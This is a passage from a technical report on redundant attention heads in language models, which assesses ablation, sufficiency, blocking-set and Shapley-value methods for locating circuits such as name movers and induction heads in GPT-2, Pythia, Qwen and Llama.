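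Every head changed the score by at least 1% for some choice of $K$, but not necessarily in the intact circuit. Head 9.0 reached 1% only after removing every other head that writes names had reduced the score to 0.45. The formula also uses an absolute value, so a head counts as contributing even if removing it improves the score, as with head 10.7.

I would not rely much on the smallest contributions. The table gives the intact circuit a score of 2.62, but a gap of 0.46 from 3.56 implies 3.10. The paper doesn't explain this difference, which is twelve times the contribution of head 9.0.

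### A smaller circuit that was just as faithful

Wang and colleagues also tested a "naive" circuit with 13 heads, half as many as the full circuit. It had the three name movers, the four S-inhibition heads and two heads from each class that detects the repetition, but no backups or negative heads. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit. The naive circuit would be the better explanation if faithfulness were the only criterion.

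It probably did so well because its omissions offset each other. Leaving out the negative heads raises the logit difference, while leaving out the backup heads and the other detecting heads lowers it.

The completeness criterion tests whether a circuit leaves out anything the model can use. When Wang and colleagues removed random sets or whole classes of heads, the model kept a much higher score than the naive circuit. The gap was clearest for the name movers, because the naive circuit leaves out their backups. But on the greedily chosen sets, the naive circuit and the larger circuit did about equally badly. The larger circuit accounts better for the redundancy the researchers knew about, but it still leaves out something the model can use.

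### Minimal sufficient sets and blocking sets

Completeness compares scores, but sets are often easier to reason about if we fix a threshold and treat the behaviour as either present or absent. A set of heads is sufficient if the behaviour is present when those heads run normally and all others output their replacement values. A minimal sufficient set is one that becomes insufficient if any member is dropped. A blocking set is a set of heads whose joint removal destroys the behaviour.

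Removing a set $B$ and running all the other heads alone are the same experiment if both use the same replacement values. A set therefore blocks the behaviour exactly when its complement is insufficient, so a full list of sufficient sets determines all the blocking sets. The earlier conflict between necessity and sufficiency thus disappears once we test every set. This equivalence no longer holds if a researcher uses zeros in one test and means in the other.

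Suppose a model has only three heads, A, B and C, and shows the behaviour if either A and B both work or C works. (Here C is a single head, not a circuit.) There are eight sets of heads to test.

| Heads left running | Behaviour | Heads removed | Do the removed heads form a blocking set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | Present | None | No |
| A, B | Present | C | No |
| A, C | Present | B | No |
| B, C | Present | A | No |
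| C | Present | A, B | No |
| A | Absent | B, C | Yes |
| B | Absent | A, C | Yes |
| None | Absent | A, B, C | Yes |

The minimal sufficient sets are {A, B} and {C}. The smallest blocking sets are {A, C} and {B, C}. Removing any single head leaves the behaviour intact, so removing heads one at a time would identify none of them. Running heads one at a time would identify only C.

Each blocking set in the example shares at least one head with each minimal sufficient set. This holds in general if the behaviour is monotone, meaning that letting more heads run never destroys it. If a blocking set $B$ shared no head with a sufficient set $S$, removing $B$ would leave all of $S$ running. By monotonicity, the behaviour would still be present, so $B$ would not be a blocking set.

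If the behaviour is monotone, a complete and minimal circuit is the union of all the minimal sufficient sets, which in the example is {A, B, C}. To see why, suppose a circuit leaves out a head from some minimal sufficient set $S$. Let $K$ be all the heads of the circuit that are not in $S$. After we remove $K$ from both the model and the circuit, the model still has all of $S$ and shows the behaviour, but the circuit has only part of $S$ and doesn't. A complete circuit therefore contains every minimal sufficient set. If the circuit is also minimal, then for each of its heads we can remove some set of other heads so that the circuit shows the behaviour with that head but not without it. Each head therefore belongs to a minimal sufficient set.

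A faithful circuit can also omit an entire alternative route. {C} is sufficient and as small as possible, but it leaves out the route through A and B.

### What negative heads do to monotonicity

These results can fail when some heads are negative, because running one more head can remove the behaviour. Suppose heads A, B and N add 4, 3 and −3 to the logit difference, and the behaviour requires a total of at least 3. Together they give 4, so the behaviour is present. Removing B leaves $4 - 3 = 1$, so {B} is a blocking set. But A alone gives 4, so {A} is a minimal sufficient set, and the two sets have no head in common.

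The Mary-and-John circuit isn't monotone either. With 11.10 removed, the circuit scores 3.13 if 10.7 is running and 4.07 if it isn't, so at a threshold of 3.5 only the smaller set is sufficient. The name mover 9.6 normally helps, but once 9.9 and 10.0 are removed, removing it too raises the score from 1.91 to 2.11, possibly because other heads respond to its absence.

Searches that remove one component at a time can also go wrong, as Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, show with a small example. A network takes an input $x$ between 0 and 1, and its output is

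$$u - v + w, \qquad u = v = \max(0, x), \quad w = x.$$

The output is always $x$, because $u$ and $v$ cancel. Setting any one of $u$, $v$ and $w$ to zero changes the output, so a search that removes one at a time would keep all three. But $w$ alone computes $x$, so removing $u$ and $v$ together leaves the output unchanged.

A similar problem arises even without negative heads if a circuit must match the model's score rather than exceed a threshold. A small circuit may match that score exactly, and adding a helpful head would then raise the circuit's score above the model's.

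### Circuits with provable guarantees

Hadad and colleagues recover monotonicity by making the test of sufficiency stricter. Researchers usually check a circuit on a finite sample of inputs with one choice of replacement values. Hadad and colleagues instead certify that the circuit's output stays within a tolerance $\delta$ of the model's under two kinds of variation:

- **Input robustness:** the match holds for every input in a continuous region around the chosen examples, with the components outside the circuit fixed at given values.
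- **Patching robustness:** the match holds on the chosen examples for every combination of values that the outside components could take on some input in a continuous region.

To certify either one, they join a copy of the circuit to the full model and pass the combined network to a verifier, a program that calculates bounds on a network's output over a whole region instead of sampling points from it. The circuit passes if the bounds show that the two outputs cannot differ by more than $\delta$.

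Requiring both guarantees together can make the test monotone, meaning that a circuit that passes will still pass after a component is added. The added component computes its own value instead of receiving a replacement. The earlier test already covered this value as one of the possible replacements, so the larger circuit is tested only on cases that the smaller one has passed. This is true even if the new component works against the answer.

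The argument needs two conditions. The region that supplies replacement values must include the region of inputs, and any combination of component values taken from different inputs must be one that a single input could produce. The second condition is hard to meet. For instance, two heads whose outputs vary but always agree would violate it.

With a monotone test, one pass through the components, dropping each one that can be spared, ends at a minimal sufficient set. To find out whether a still smaller circuit exists, the researchers use blocking sets:

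1. Remove components one at a time, then in pairs, then in threes, and record each set whose removal breaks the match with the model.
2. Find the smallest set that includes at least one member of every recorded blocking set. Computer scientists call this a minimum hitting set.
3. Test that set as a circuit. If it passes, it is the smallest possible circuit. If it fails, its size is still a lower bound.

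The lower bound holds because every sufficient set must contain at least one head from every blocking set, so no sufficient set can be smaller than the minimum hitting set. In the three-head example, the recorded blocking sets would be {A, C} and {B, C}. The smallest set that contains a head from each is {C}, which passes the sufficiency test, so no smaller circuit exists.

The experiments used image classifiers, and the components were neurons or convolutional filters (pattern detectors that a network applies across an image), not attention heads. The table compares circuits that the researchers found by sampling inputs against circuits certified for input robustness. Each figure is an average over 100 circuits, except the share that held, which is the percentage of circuits found by sampling that matched the model throughout the region.

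| Dataset | Time with sampling | Sampled circuits that held | Time with certification | Components, sampled | Components, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.23 s | 46.5% | 50 min | 16.5 | 19.2 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.31 s | 19.2% | 10 min | 12.6 | 15.8 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 0.11 s | 27.6% | 17 min | 28.9 | 29.6 |
| TaxiNet (runway images) | 0.01 s | 9.5% | 3 min | 5.8 | 6.8 |

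Hadad and colleagues found that most circuits that appeared faithful on sampled inputs failed on some nearby input, and that adding a few components fixed the failures. When they applied the patching test to circuits found with zero or mean replacement, only 33% to 63% passed. Certifying patching robustness took 3 to 90 minutes per circuit.

The search for blocking sets covered sets of up to three components. In some runs, the circuit from the simple one-pass search was the same size as the lower bound, which proves that no smaller circuit exists.

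Applying this to language models would be hard. GPT-2 small has nearly 500,000 sets of up to three heads, and each would need its own verification query. Finding a minimum hitting set is also NP-complete, although existing solvers can often find one. Hadad and colleagues accept that verifiers can't yet handle state-of-the-art models. Prompts also consist of discrete tokens, so it isn't obvious which continuous region of inputs would be meaningful.

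The smallest circuit can also be incomplete. In the three-head example it is {C}, which leaves out the route through A and B, and a proof that {C} is the smallest does not reveal that route. For redundant heads, the recorded blocking sets may be more useful than the final circuit, since they show which heads have to be removed together.

### Shapley values

Lists of sets quickly become unwieldy, and researchers often want one number per head. The Shapley value, from the theory of cooperative games, was designed to divide a team's earnings among its members. Start with every head ablated and restore the heads one at a time in a random order. A head's Shapley value is the average amount by which restoring it raises the score. With $n$ heads,

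$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq M \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\big[F(S \cup \{i\}) - F(S)\big].$$

The values of all the heads add up to the difference between the intact model and the fully ablated one.

For two heads there are only two orders. Suppose A and B are substitutes, so that the score is 4 if either is running and 0 if neither is. When A comes first, it raises the score from 0 to 4. When A comes second, it adds nothing. Its Shapley value is therefore

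$$\phi_A = \tfrac{1}{2}(4 - 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(4 - 4) = 2,$$

and B's is the same. The first term is A's necessity after B has been removed, $N(A \mid \{B\})$, and the second is its necessity in the intact model, $N(A \mid \varnothing)$. The Shapley value averages the two tests that disagreed earlier.

This splits the credit fairly but does not show why it had to be split. The last column in the table is the usual interaction score, $F(\{A,B\}) - F(\{A\}) - F(\{B\}) + F(\varnothing)$. Its sign is opposite to that of the interaction between losses used earlier in this report, so substitutes now have a negative score.

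| Relation between A and B | A alone | B alone | Both | Shapley value of each | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | −4 |
| They add up | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Both are needed | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 | +4 |

All six Shapley values are 2, so one cannot tell from them whether removing A would leave the score unchanged, halve it or reduce it to zero. The degree of responsibility from the previous section does at least differ between the first case (1/2) and the last (1).

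Shapley values also can't distinguish an active head from an inactive backup. If B writes the name only when A is removed, the scores are the same as in the top row. Each head gets 2, although A produced the whole answer in the intact run.

Bouchaffra (2026), in *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads*, uses another way of writing the Shapley value that makes the split easier to see. Each set of heads has a "dividend", which is the part of its score that its smaller subsets don't account for, and the members share it equally:

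$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \ni i} \frac{\Delta(S)}{|S|}.$$

When A and B are substitutes, each has a dividend of 4, and the pair has a dividend of $4 - 4 - 4 = -4$. Each head gets its own dividend plus half the pair's, which is $4 - 2 = 2$. When both heads are needed, the single dividends are 0 and the pair's is 4, so each head again gets 2.

Bouchaffra's own measurements are of the statistical overlap between the positions that heads attend to most, over 500 mathematics problems. They don't show whether heads can replace one another, because they don't measure the effect of removing heads. In the first layer of BERT, nearly every pair of heads had an overlap of 6.215, which Bouchaffra interprets as uniform redundancy. But 6.215 is the natural logarithm of 500, the highest value that 500 examples can give. The overlap would reach this value if each problem produced a distinct attention pattern in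 every head, regardless of what the heads do.

### Interaction scores for more than two heads

With more than two heads, the interaction between A and B depends on which other heads are running. The Shapley interaction index is a weighted average of the interaction over all these contexts. For three heads, it is the mean of the interaction with the third head absent and the interaction with it present.

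Positive and negative interactions can cancel in this average. Suppose the behaviour is worth 1 and requires any two of heads A, B and C. If C is absent, A and B are both needed, and their interaction is $1 - 0 - 0 + 0 = +1$. If C is present, either of them is enough, and their interaction is $1 - 1 - 1 + 0 = -1$. The index is 0, the same as for two heads that never interact.

Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, prove a related result for a model whose answer depends on whether the sum of three binary inputs is odd or even. Knowing only one or two of the inputs doesn't help predict the answer. Some published interaction scores are zero for every pair, and others are 1/4 or −1/4 depending on the input. Neither kind of score shows that the three inputs work only as a group. Aghilar and colleagues note that they have shown an exact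 failure in one minimal example, not that such scores always fail.

Their alternative is to report the range of a head's effects instead of the average. Let $G(i \mid S)$ be the rise in score when head $i$ joins the running heads $S$. They define

$$U_i = \min_S G(i \mid S), \qquad R_i = G(i \mid \varnothing) - U_i, \qquad S_i = \max_S G(i \mid S) - G(i \mid \varnothing),$$

and call these quantities uniqueness, redundancy and synergy. Redundancy is thus the difference between a head's gain alone and its gain in the least favourable context. Synergy is how much more it gains in the most favourable one.

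### Ten heads in the Mary-and-John task

Aghilar and colleagues applied these definitions to ten heads in GPT-2 small. They ran all 1,024 combinations of the heads, replacing the output of each excluded head with its mean, and repeated the experiment with five samples of 30 prompts. "Alone" therefore means that the other nine heads are ablated. The table gives values for six of the heads, in units of logit difference.

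| Head | Role | Gain alone | Smallest gain | Largest gain | "Redundancy" | "Synergy" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.6 | Name mover | 0.153 | −1.214 | 0.191 | 1.368 | 0.038 |
| 9.9 | Name mover | −0.052 | −0.271 | 0.534 | 0.219 | 0.586 |
| 10.0 | Name mover | −0.235 | −0.245 | 0.783 | 0.010 | 1.018 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | 0.467 | 0.320 | 1.815 | 0.147 | 1.348 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.369 | 0.222 | 1.508 | 0.148 | 1.139 |
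| 3.0 | Duplicate-token | 0.320 | 0.156 | 1.116 | 0.164 | 0.796 |

Head 9.6 has by far the highest redundancy score, 1.368, but most of that score does not reflect redundancy in the ordinary sense. If another head merely did the same job, the gain from adding 9.6 would fall from 0.153 to 0, and its redundancy would be 0.153. The score is higher because adding 9.6 lowers the logit difference by 1.214 in some context. Aghilar and colleagues take this negative effect as a sign of backup behaviour. However, Wang and colleagues list 9.6 as one of the three regular name movers, and a head can lower the logit difference in some context without being a backup.

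The measure can also miss real substitutes. Suppose two name movers, A and B, can each produce the answer, but only if a steering head H is running. Adding A alone gains 0, adding it to H gains 1, and adding it to B and H gains 0. A's redundancy is $0 - 0 = 0$ and its synergy is 1, although B can fully replace A whenever H is running. This may be why head 10.0 has almost no redundancy. Without the S-inhibition heads, a name mover gets little information about which name to copy, so its gain alone is a poor baseline.

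The scores for pairs avoid this problem. For each pair, Aghilar and colleagues calculate the interaction in all 256 possible contexts formed by the other eight heads. The highest positive value is the pair's synergy, and the absolute value of the most negative one is its redundancy. In the example with H, the pair A and B would correctly get a redundancy of 1 and a synergy of 0. The next table shows the averages for several pairs of roles.

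| Pair of roles | Synergy | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| Two name movers | 0.272 | 0.165 |
| Two S-inhibition heads | 0.200 | 0.039 |
| Induction and S-inhibition | 0.383 | 0.003 |
| Duplicate-token and S-inhibition | 0.266 | 0.000 |
| Duplicate-token and induction | 0.000 | 0.226 |

The paper's captions describe pairs with the same role as dominated by redundancy, but in its numbers synergy is higher than redundancy for both name movers and S-inhibition heads. When the researchers extended the analysis to 26 heads, redundancy was slightly higher than synergy, at 0.236 against 0.203 for name movers and 0.158 against 0.148 for S-inhibition heads. Those 26 heads differ from Wang and colleagues' circuit in three places, and the name movers now included head 10.10, which Wang and colleagues class as a backup. Whether two heads count as mainly redundant or mainly synergistic therefore depends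 on which other heads the analysis includes.

The result for the duplicate-token head 3.0 and the induction head 5.5 is more convincing. The two heads showed redundancy with each other and no synergy in any context, which fits Wang and colleagues' finding that both kinds of head signal, in different ways, that a name is repeated. Both also showed synergy with the S-inhibition heads that read their signal, as expected for heads that work in series. But these effects are small compared with a total logit difference of about 3.5.

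Aghilar and colleagues say that ordinary patching of single heads barely detects 9.9, 10.0 and the previous-token head 4.11. This is true only of their version of patching, which restores one head while the other nine are ablated. Wang and colleagues changed one head at a time in an otherwise intact model, and 9.9 and 10.0 were among the first heads they found.

A maximum over 256 contexts can also come from a single unusual combination of heads, or from noise in 30 prompts. Showing how the interaction varies across all the contexts would be more informative. With a threshold for the behaviour, the same 1,024 runs would also give every minimal sufficient set and blocking set among the ten heads, which would show directly which heads can replace which others.

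## Induction heads: one function shared by many heads

The name movers handle one kind of sentence, and GPT-2 small has only three of them. Induction heads are more general. When the token "A" appears again after an earlier "A B", an induction head attends to the earlier "B" and raises the logit of "B". For example, after "Professor Okafor arrived late. Professor", it raises the logit of "Okafor".

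The head depends on another head in an earlier layer:

1. A previous-token head attends from "Okafor" to the token before it and writes "Professor" into the residual stream at the position of "Okafor".
2. At the second "Professor", the induction head's query matches the position that now carries "Professor", so the head attends to "Okafor".
3. The induction head copies the identity of "Okafor" to the current position, which raises the logit of "Okafor".

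Elhage and colleagues described this circuit in small models in 2021. The usual reference is a 2022 paper by Olsson and colleagues, who connected the appearance of induction heads during training with a sudden drop in the model's loss. They proposed that these heads account for much of in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt.

### What the attention pattern shows

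Researchers usually find induction heads by where they attend. One method feeds the model a block of $T$ random tokens followed by an exact copy of the block. For a position $i$ in the copy, the token to predict is $T - 1$ positions back, so the score of head $h$ is the average over the copy of

$$A_h(i,\; i - (T - 1)),$$

where $A_h$ is the head's attention weight. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* ranks heads this way. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, divides the attention on "B" by what "B" would get if the head spread its attention evenly, and counts a head as an induction head if the ratio is at least 50.

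Neither score involves an intervention. A head can attend to the right token and still contribute little or even harm performance. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) forced heads in a small model to attend perfectly. In one case, accuracy with only one such head running was 70.7%, compared with 50% for choosing at random between the two candidate labels. They also trained a model with a head that attended only to the wrong label, and the model still learned the task by copying both labels and subtracting the wrong one.

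Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, found a more troubling case in Llama-3.2-3B. Ablating the sixteen heads with the highest induction scores raised the model's preference for the right answer by about a nat, so these heads had been lowering that preference on the task.

### Removing one head and keeping one head

Singh and colleagues' model has two layers of eight heads and no MLPs. Each input contains two images of characters, each followed by a label, and then one of the two characters again. For example, the sequence "A 0 B 1 A" should produce "0". The labels are drawn again for every sequence from a set of five, so memorising which label goes with which character does not help. The trained model was right 99.99% of the time and generalised to characters it had not seen in training.

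The researchers scored each second-layer head by its attention to the right label minus its attention to the wrong one. All eight heads behaved like induction heads to some extent, and Head 3 was the strongest. They then compared switching off one second-layer head with switching off all but one.

| Second-layer heads running | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All eight | 99.99% |
| All except Head 3 | about 98% |
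| All except any one of the others | almost unchanged |
| Head 3 only | 98% |
| Head 2 only | 75% |
| Head 5 only | 65% |

The model stays close to its maximum score when any one of seven of the eight heads is removed, so removal tests reveal almost nothing about those seven. When only one head is kept, the score ranges from 50% to 98% depending on which head it is, and closely tracks that head's induction strength. The same correlation holds across five models trained from different starting weights. Singh and colleagues conclude that removal tests alone can lead researchers to dismiss heads that perform a function.

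Heads in the first layer also share a function. Three of them attend to the previous token, but removing them one at a time suggested that only one mattered much. When the researchers kept only one head in each layer, each of the three performed above chance with at least one of the strongest induction heads. The best pair reached 90%.

### Why Singh and colleagues call the heads additive

Their main argument is that the model does about equally well with only Head 3 and with everything except Head 3. That result fits an OR gate just as well. Better evidence comes from switching on the second-layer heads in order of strength. The loss fell with each additional head, even when Head 3 stayed off throughout. In a strict OR gate, the later heads would not have reduced the loss further.

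A falling loss doesn't prove that the contributions add up exactly, because a head that contributes less when others are running would also lower the loss. But addition can explain why the removal test showed so little effect. If the logit difference between the two labels is $d$, the loss is $\log(1 + e^{-d})$. Suppose, for illustration, that Head 3 adds 4 to $d$ and the other seven heads together add another 4.

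| Heads running | Logit difference | Probability of the right label | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50% | 0.693 |
| Head 3 only | 4 | 98.2% | 0.018 |
| The other seven | 4 | 98.2% | 0.018 |
| All eight | 8 | 99.97% | 0.0003 |

Removing Head 3 raises the loss by 0.018 if the other heads are on and by 0.675 if they are off. In both cases, it contributes 4 to the logit difference. Like either head of the additive pair discussed earlier, Head 3 is unnecessary for the right answer but supplies half of the margin. Singh and colleagues reported accuracy and loss for these ablations, so measuring the same runs in logits would strengthen their claim of additivity.

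The model doesn't need several induction heads during training either. The researchers trained it eight more times with only one second-layer head active, a different one each time. Every version learned the task nearly perfectly, but more slowly than the full model. The redundancy also arose without dropout. In this model, several heads may do the same job because they all learn it at once, which lowers the loss faster.

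Singh and colleagues also asked whether the weaker heads specialise in sequences that Head 3 gets wrong. Alone, Head 3 failed on 1,553 of the 78,400 training sequences. Head 5 did worse on those than it did overall, getting 56% right compared with 65%. But with perfect attention, Head 3 made relatively many mistakes on two of the five labels, which Heads 1 and 5 almost always copied correctly. The researchers leave the question open.

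### Removing groups of heads from pretrained models

Pretrained models have hundreds of heads, which serve many functions. In 2024, Crosbie and Shutova ablated small groups of induction heads in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B, and performance on abstract pattern-recognition tasks fell close to chance. This is good evidence that the groups mattered, but it doesn't show how much of the function lies outside them. Studies from 2026 have examined this by varying the size of the group.

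*The Communication Map of a Transformer* uses the repeated random block. It measures the gain from repetition, which is the average loss on the first block minus the average loss on the copy. In GPT-2 small, these losses are 12.61 and 0.21 nats, so the gain is 12.40. The study first mean-ablated the five heads with the highest induction scores. It then ablated a much larger "community" of heads. A clustering algorithm had grouped these heads using only the model's weights, based on how well the directions some heads write to align with the directions others read from.

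The table gives the percentage of the gain destroyed. Each control is the median of five random sets as large as the whole community.

| Model | Heads in community | Top five heads | Community without them | Whole community | Random heads, same layers | Random heads outside the community |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 30 | 60.8 | 72.9 | 94.7 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| GPT-2 medium | 47 | 4.7 | 75.4 | 93.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
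| GPT-2 large | 184 | 3.6 | 102.0 | 108.5 | 20.3 | 23.9 |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 32 | 63.7 | 100.5 | 101.3 | 97.1 | 63.5 |
| Pythia-160M | 25 | 60.0 | 92.1 | 86.2 | 27.4 | 6.9 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 443 | 41.3 | 96.9 | 97.1 | 90.5 | 2.9 |

The controls rule out some of these rows as evidence. In GPT-Neo, removing random heads does nearly as much damage as removing the community, and the study treats that model as a caveat. Excluding it leaves a range of 3.6% to 60.8% for the top five. In Pythia-2.8B, the community takes up more than half of the heads in 17 layers, so the same-layer control had to draw 222 of its 443 heads from the community itself. That control's 90.5% is therefore little evidence either way. The control from outside the community destroyed only 2.9%, but it isn't matched by layer.

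In GPT-2 large, ablating the community also raised the loss on ordinary text by 4.8 nats, which is severe general damage. The percentage exceeds 100 because the ablated model predicted the copy worse than the first block. The results are cleanest in GPT-2 small and medium.

Even there, the percentages can mislead. GPT-2 medium lost only 4.7% of the gain, but its loss on the copy rose from 0.20 to 0.62 nats, which means the typical (geometric mean) probability it gave the right token fell from 82% to 54%. The gain starts at more than 12 nats because random tokens are so hard to predict, so a model can lose a good deal of accuracy and still keep most of the gain.

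The study suggests that the rest of the community contains redundant mechanisms for induction. This is probably only part of the explanation for GPT-2 small. Removing the 25 other heads eliminated 72.9% of the gain, even though all five top induction heads were still active. If those 25 were only backups for the top five, removing them should have had little effect.

Some of these 25 heads seem to supply the induction heads with input. One is L4H11, a previous-token head that connects more strongly to each of the five induction heads than any other earlier head does. Removing L4H11 alone destroyed 1.9% of the gain, and removing the other 24 destroyed 13.5%. Removing all 25 destroyed 72.9%, far more than the sum. It seems that L4H11 and some of the other 24 can replace one another, perhaps in passing on the previous token. The study didn't test which of the 24 can do this, and the 13.5% is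 hard to interpret because removing one of the five random control sets for the 24 destroyed 36.1%.

### Eleven heads in Pythia-410M

Xu's test repeats a single pair of tokens instead of a whole block. Each of the 2,000 prompts contains two random tokens "A B", then filler, then "A" again, and the model has to rank "B" first. Xu zeroed larger and larger sets of heads in Pythia-410M.

| Heads zeroed | Accuracy | Right answers out of 2,000 |
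|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7% | 74 |
| 3 | 0.85% | 17 |
| 8, with a ratio of at least 100 | 0.10% | 2 |
| 11, with a ratio of at least 50 | 0% | 0 |

Xu concludes that the model spreads induction over more heads, each with a weaker pattern, and that earlier attempts missed some of them. The trend is plausible, but the baseline is so low that the step from eight heads to eleven is a difference of two answers. Xu gives no random control for this table. Xu also chose the cut-off of 50 because it brought this model to 0%, so the 0% result is not independent confirmation.

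The comparisons in larger models are better controlled. In Pythia-1B, zeroing three induction heads lowered accuracy from 4.05% to 0.25%, while zeroing three random heads from the same layers raised it slightly, to 4.40%. In OLMo-1B, zeroing three induction heads lowered accuracy from 1.00% to 0.05%, while zeroing random heads raised it to 2.20%. In OLMoE-1B-7B, zeroing four induction heads lowered accuracy from 4.80% to 0%, but zeroing four random heads also lowered it, to 1.30%.

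Zeroing eight or nine previous-token heads instead reduced accuracy to between 0% and 0.30% in all three models. We therefore can't tell from a group ablation that eliminates induction whether the removed heads copy the answer or only prepare the input.

In Pythia-1B, Xu zeroed eleven random heads as a control, matched by layer to a larger set of induction heads, and accuracy unexpectedly rose from 4.05% to 36.05%. Eight other random draws gave accuracies from 0.65% to 28.30%, so a single random set is not an adequate control here. The rise also suggests that the model can copy far more often than it does, and that other heads normally suppress the copying. Xu tried several smaller ablations to find the heads responsible, but none produced a comparable rise.

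### Readers and brakes in few-shot learning

Gao and Gao traced how heads of this kind work in a more realistic task. Their prompts list up to twelve sentences, each followed by an arbitrary label, such as "foo" for pleasant sentences and "bar" for complaints. The model then has to label a new sentence. An ordinary induction head would find no match, because the new sentence does not appear earlier in the prompt.

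In Qwen3-4B, about twenty middle-layer heads write the class of each sentence into the residual stream at the position of its label. About ninety later heads, which Gao and Gao call readers, attend from the end of the prompt to the labels whose class matches that of the new sentence, and copy those labels. They are in effect induction heads that match a class instead of a token. Another two dozen heads, the "brakes", write against the most recent label.

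Gao and Gao measured the margin, which is the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the incorrect one. They used one set of prompts to choose the heads and another to test them.

| Heads ablated | Change in margin, Qwen3-4B | Change in margin, Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| 20 readers | −0.74 | −0.56 |
| 20 random heads | +0.02 | 0.00 |
| 24 brakes | +1.39 | +1.90 |
| 24 random heads | +0.22 | +0.12 |

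Removing any single head had a much smaller effect. In Qwen, removing the most important reader caused a loss of 0.09 nats. In Llama, removing a single head changed the margin by no more than 0.03 for 271 of the 288 heads examined. Backup heads aren't needed to explain these figures, since twenty readers that each contribute about 0.04 would account for the loss of 0.74.

According to Gao and Gao, there are many readers because each head can write only a little. No head in Qwen directly adds more than 0.2 nats to the answer, so a margin of 1.3 nats needs at least seven heads.

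That can't be the whole reason. If the readers differed only in strength, turning up a few should make up for losing the others. Removing seventeen of the twenty readers lowered the margin by 0.89 nats for rare-word labels such as "zorp". Multiplying the remaining three readers' output by four reduced that drop only to 0.46 nats, and multiplying it by eight made the drop larger. Gao and Gao infer that the other readers carry information these three lack. Such a strong boost may also push later layers outside their normal range, since multiplying the three by eight harmed the intact model too.

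### A circuit that beats the model

Gao and Gao then tested whether the heads they had named were sufficient. At the last position of the prompt, they kept a set of heads and the late MLPs and replaced every other head's output with that head's output on another prompt with the same two labels. All other positions ran normally, so the test covers only how the model reads the stored labels. The margins below are calculated from the changes they report for Qwen, which has 1,152 heads.

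| Heads kept at the last position | Margin, "foo" and "bar" | Margin, rare words |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,152 | 0.55 | 1.14 |
| None | −0.14 | 0.19 |
| Random set of about 79 | −0.10 | 0.16 |
| 79 named heads | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| 189 named heads | 1.44 | 2.40 |

They describe the 79 heads as keeping about 60% of the margin on both kinds of label, but the figures in the table give 49% and 59%. Subtracting the score with no heads kept, as in the corrected measure of faithfulness, changes these to 59% and 51%. Either way, the named heads do much better than a random set.

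The replacement value mattered as much as the choice of heads. When Gao and Gao used average outputs over ordinary text as the replacement values, the margin was about −0.8 whether they kept the named heads, random heads or none, so the test no longer distinguished these cases.

The larger circuit adds 110 heads, which Gao and Gao found using prompts whose labels were meaningful words. Its margin is more than double the intact model's, because many of the heads it leaves out reduce the margin. They call the circuit complete within the layers where the mechanism operates, since almost nothing outside it helps any more. But this 189-head circuit is less faithful than the 79-head one. Its margin differs from the intact model's by 0.89 and 1.26 nats, a larger error than keeping no heads at all (0.69 and 0.95).

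A circuit that reproduces the model's behaviour would have to include the brakes, even though each one lowers the score by which researchers usually judge a circuit. The readers favour recent examples, and without the brakes the model tends to choose whichever label came last. The average margin does not show this tendency because it rises with the model's confidence and does not account for the order of the examples.

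This suggests that a sparse circuit for this task will be hard to find. The 189 heads are already 16% of the model, and a faithful circuit would also need many of the remaining brakes. It is also unclear which of the 189 could be removed. Gao and Gao found that no single reader or brake is necessary in the intact network, but they did not run Wang and colleagues' minimality test, which removes other heads first.

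### Substitutes, shares and sets that are too small

Singh and colleagues' results best fit the view that each head contributes an additive share of the function. The heads are substitutes only in the sense that several different subsets of them can produce the right label, and each additional head still lowers the loss.

The results for the GPT-2 models are more mixed. In GPT-2 medium, removing the top five heads destroyed 4.7% of the gain with the rest of the community intact, and a further 18.0% once the rest had been removed. This means that the two groups partly substitute for each other, and that the top five were too small a set to represent the function. In GPT-2 small, removing either the top five or the other 25 heads destroyed more than half of the gain, so neither group can replace the other. This is better explained by heads working in series, with some substitution among the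 heads that supply the input.

For Pythia-410M, the evidence weakly favours the explanation that the set of heads was too small. Xu's experiments on the smallest model allow a better check because they include removals of single heads. That model has 51 million parameters and had learned to recall a codeword from earlier in a text. Removing each of four heads separately lowered accuracy by 1.2, 3.6, 7.1 and 24.7 percentage points, a total of 36.6. Removing all four together lowered it by 69.2 points, from 84.3% to 15.1%, while removing four other heads from the same layer made no difference. The combined drop may exceed the total because the heads can substitute for one another, or because their separate contributions add up to keep the right answer's score above its competitors'. Accuracy can't distinguish between these explanations.

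Gao and Gao's readers are the clearest case of additive shares in a pretrained model, although the shares are not interchangeable. Adding heads to the 79-head circuit took the margin past the model's own value, so the circuit's size does not fully explain its low score. The circuit must also contain the right balance of heads that promote the answer and heads that oppose it.

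## Does redundancy undermine localisation?

A sceptic can turn the evidence on redundant heads into a general argument against localisation:

1. A function is located in a head only if the head is both necessary and sufficient for it.
2. For some functions, several heads can each do the job.
3. If several heads can each do the job, none of them is necessary.
4. Therefore, those functions are not located in any head.

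The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who wants to keep localisation has to reject or qualify one of them.

### The premises

Premise 1 is plausible on only one of the three readings of "the function lives in A". If it means that A *can* perform the function, B's existence makes no difference, so both heads qualify.

If the claim is that A *does* perform the function on this prompt, A can cause the answer, alone or together with B, without being necessary for it.

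The claim that a function is located in head A implies that A is necessary only if it means that the model *cannot do without* A. On that reading, the sceptic's conclusion is true, but it shows only that no head is indispensable when another can replace it, which is what redundancy means.

Premise 3 holds only while the other heads are in place, since A becomes necessary once B is gone.

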